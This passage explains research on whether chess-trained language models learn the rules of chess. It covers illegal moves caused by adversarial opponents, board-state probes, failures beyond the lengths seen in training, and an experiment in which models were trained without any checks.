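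The model trained on human games seems much safer in the middle column. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because it plays sensible moves, which steer the game back towards familiar positions. The results with random openings support this. When games began with 60 random moves, the model's failure rate against the strongest opponent rose from 39% to 86%, and it failed in half the games even against an opponent that moved at random.

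Some tests in unfamiliar positions have gone better. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters and found that it consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data. They took this as evidence that it had learned basic rules and could combine them in new ways. A model can do well on a fixed set of strange positions and still be unsound, because an opponent that searches for errors can find positions that the set left out.

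### Whether the model lost the board or the rule

A probe might show whether an illegal move came from a wrong board or a wrong rule. If the model chooses its moves using the board that the probe reads, then an opponent that corrupts this board should cause many illegal moves. Against the model trained on human games, that opponent caused an illegal move in only 6% of games, compared with 29% when White played the moves the model predicted.

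Only 19% of the illegal moves that the model played against this opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so the probed board seldom explained them. Training the probe together with the model didn't help much. On the larger collections, the jointly trained probes identified almost every square correctly, but the models were about as easy to defeat as before. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the probed boards had little causal influence on which moves most of their models chose.

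This seems to conflict with Karvonen's experiment, in which deleting a piece from a model's internal board changed the moves it played. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer of the network. An earlier layer could use the board to work out the legal moves, leaving a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the output. Their results show that an accurate probe is poor evidence of soundness, but they don't rule out that earlier layers use an internal board.

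The strongest opponent mostly caused errors that look like failures to apply a rule, such as moving a blocked piece or moving a piece in the wrong direction. Balogh and Jelasity caution that these errors can also occur because the model has the board position wrong.

### From a legal-move rate to a whole game

The last opponent in the table helps show how well the legal-move rate on ordinary test games predicts what happens when a model generates its own game. White always plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model in effect generates the whole game, with any illegal moves by White corrected.

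The constant-error formula needs the number of moves the model makes as Black, which is half the average length of these games after the opening. For the three models trained on large collections with plain next-token prediction, it gives:

| Training games | Legal-move rate | Moves by the model | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Illegal moves | False endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
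| 10 million random | 99.86% | 23 | 3% | 17% | 6% | 9% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 36 | 8% | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 42 | 6% | 29% | 3% | 21% |

The last two columns don't add up to the actual failures, because some failures fit neither category. The versions trained with a board probe failed in 19% to 27% of games, but the formula predicts 4% to 9%.

Most of the gap comes from false endings. For the model trained on human games, game length partly explains them. About 70% of the human games stopped before the rules required it, usually because someone resigned after a blunder. Nobody resigns in the test, so the games last about 95 moves including the opening, compared with 70 in the training data, and the model reaches many positions where a human game would already have ended. Game length can't be the whole explanation, because the Stockfish games contain no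 early endings and the model trained on them still ended 14% of its games too soon. In games that finished with checkmate or stalemate, that model produced the end-of-game token after the final move and nowhere else only 25% of the time.

The Stockfish and human models make illegal moves less often than the formula predicts, while the random model makes them about twice as often as predicted. The change in positions may explain both results. A model trained on sensible games that always plays its top choice will tend to stay in familiar positions, which are easier than those in the average test game. But in random games every legal move is equally likely, so a game in which both sides always play the model's top choice is unusual among them.

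The formula greatly underestimates failures for a model trained on the human games to give every legal move equal probability. This model had the highest legal-move rate of all, 99.98%. It made about 60 moves per game against this opponent, so the formula predicts failure in 1.2% of games, but the model failed in 90%. The training games were never longer than 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many models, especially those trained this way on large collections of games, suddenly became very unreliable beyond that length.

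The rules of chess don't change at move 151, so these models are unsound, but the cause may have little to do with chess. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each place in its input, and training never updated the numbers for places beyond the end of the longest game. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with LLaMA models, which represent a token's place in the input differently. Some of these could play legal moves after move 150, although they also did worse after that point and were less sound overall.

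### A first check after games without one

A more direct way to test for a rule is to remove one of its uses from the training data and see whether the model can still apply the rule there. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with check in chess. They kept only the human games from Lichess in which neither player was ever in check, which were 9.1% of the total. They trained four models on these games, with between 9.7 million and 163 million parameters, and tested the models on the first check in each of 1,704 other games.

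Games without a check contain plenty of evidence that players may not leave their own king under attack, because players never move the king onto an attacked square or expose it by moving a piece that shields it. But these models' training games never included a king already under attack, which a player must answer by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the attack. A model that had learned the general rule should be able to work out the legal replies, while one that had learned only habits from ordinary positions might choose moves that leave the king under attack.

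The models trained without checks relied partly on learned rules and partly on habits. Marosi and Antal took positions with more than one legal reply and compared only the legal replies. These models ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of the positions, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained normally and 29% for random choice. But they gave only 45% to 52% of their total probability to legal moves, compared with 85% to 91% for the normal models, so about half of their replies to a first check would be illegal under full sampling.

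The ranking result could come from learning which moves people tend to play, so Marosi and Antal also tested whether the models responded to the position. They found pairs of boards on which the same piece, on the same square, could make the same two quiet moves. On one board the first move got the king out of check and the second left it in check, and on the other board it was the reverse. A model that did not use the position would rank the same move higher both times and never get a pair right, while random guessing would get 25% right. The smallest model trained without checks ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest in 78%. The normal models scored 93% to 97%.

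So the models had learned something about king safety that carried over to a situation missing from their training. Another test suggests it wasn't a single rule for getting out of check. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest model on 3,072 examples of replies to checks by a knight. Nothing can block a knight's attack, so these replies all moved the king or captured the knight. The model's probability on legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for other knight checks. In positions where the only legal replies were blocks, it fell from 39% to 35%, the same as after training on ordinary moves. Training on examples of blocks raised it to 89% in those positions but didn't raise it for knight checks.

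If the model had only needed to learn that a check requires a response, practice with knights should have helped with blocks too. The examples may instead have taught it to move the king or capture the attacker whenever there is a check, which is a narrower but reasonable lesson.

The evidence is also limited because Marosi and Antal trained only one model of each size on games without a check, ran each set of extra examples once, and had only 92 test positions that required a block. The models are also tiny by current standards. The share of correct pairs rose with size, but four models are too few to tell whether it would reach the level of normal training.

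### What "knowing the rules" could mean

A model is sound if it never breaks the rules, which is the strictest test of whether it knows them. All 24 of Balogh and Jelasity's models failed this test. Soundness is the right standard for deciding whether to use a model's output without a separate check, but it is a poor definition of knowledge. Some grandmasters would fail it, while a model with a filter that blocks illegal moves would pass without knowing the rules. Testing also can't establish soundness, because there are more legal games than anyone can try.

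Learning a rule can also mean being able to apply it in new cases. Random openings, detours and games without a check all test this, and models succeed to varying degrees. The experiment with checks is especially useful because the researchers knew exactly what was missing from the training data. With a large commercial model, it is hard to be sure that any ordinary kind of position is new. A model can also predict well in its own field without learning the general law behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks.

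A third possibility is that the model has the rule but sometimes fails to act on it, as people do when they are tired or short of time. Linguists call this the difference between competence and performance. This possibility makes it harder to refute the claim that the model knows the rules, since someone could explain away any illegal move as a slip. Testing it requires a prediction about slips, and a reasonable one is that the chance of a slip should depend on the position and not on the order of the moves that led to it.

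Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, give a definition that can express this. It applies to rules that a finite set of states can describe, and it has two conditions:

- After any two texts that lead to the same state, the model's behaviour differs by at most a small amount ε.
- After two texts that lead to different states, its probabilities for the continuations that the rules treat differently must differ by at least δ.

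Suppose two move orders lead to the same chess position, with the same castling rights. If a model gives an illegal castling move a probability of 1% after one order and 1.2% after the other, the error looks like one that could happen after either. If the probabilities are 1% and 60%, the model is responding to a difference in move order that doesn't affect whether castling is legal. Even then, it might have learned the castling rule and only be tracking the rook's position incorrectly. Laufer and Kleinberg tested their method on transformers trained on synthetic languages, not chess.

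The Manhattan experiment tested the idea of slips directly, and random slips on a correct map did not reproduce the network's errors. Marosi and Antal have some evidence on the other side. In a separate experiment, they included games with checks in the input to a 64-million-parameter model but didn't train it to predict the replies. In those positions, the model gave about half its probability to moves that left the king in check.

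The researchers then included replies to check in the model's training. Within a million moves, about 70,000 of them replies to check, the model had shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check. That is 0.9% of the training a new model of the same size needs to become reasonably good at answering checks. The model's ranking of the legal replies didn't change, so it seems to have learned which of them to prefer before the extra training. In models of this kind, an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty, which assigned the wrong moves to the same positions, took between 2.4 and 16 times as much training as the real one. These results fit the idea that the model had a hidden competence, but correct replies without any extra training would be stronger evidence, because the new examples may have taught the model part of the rule.
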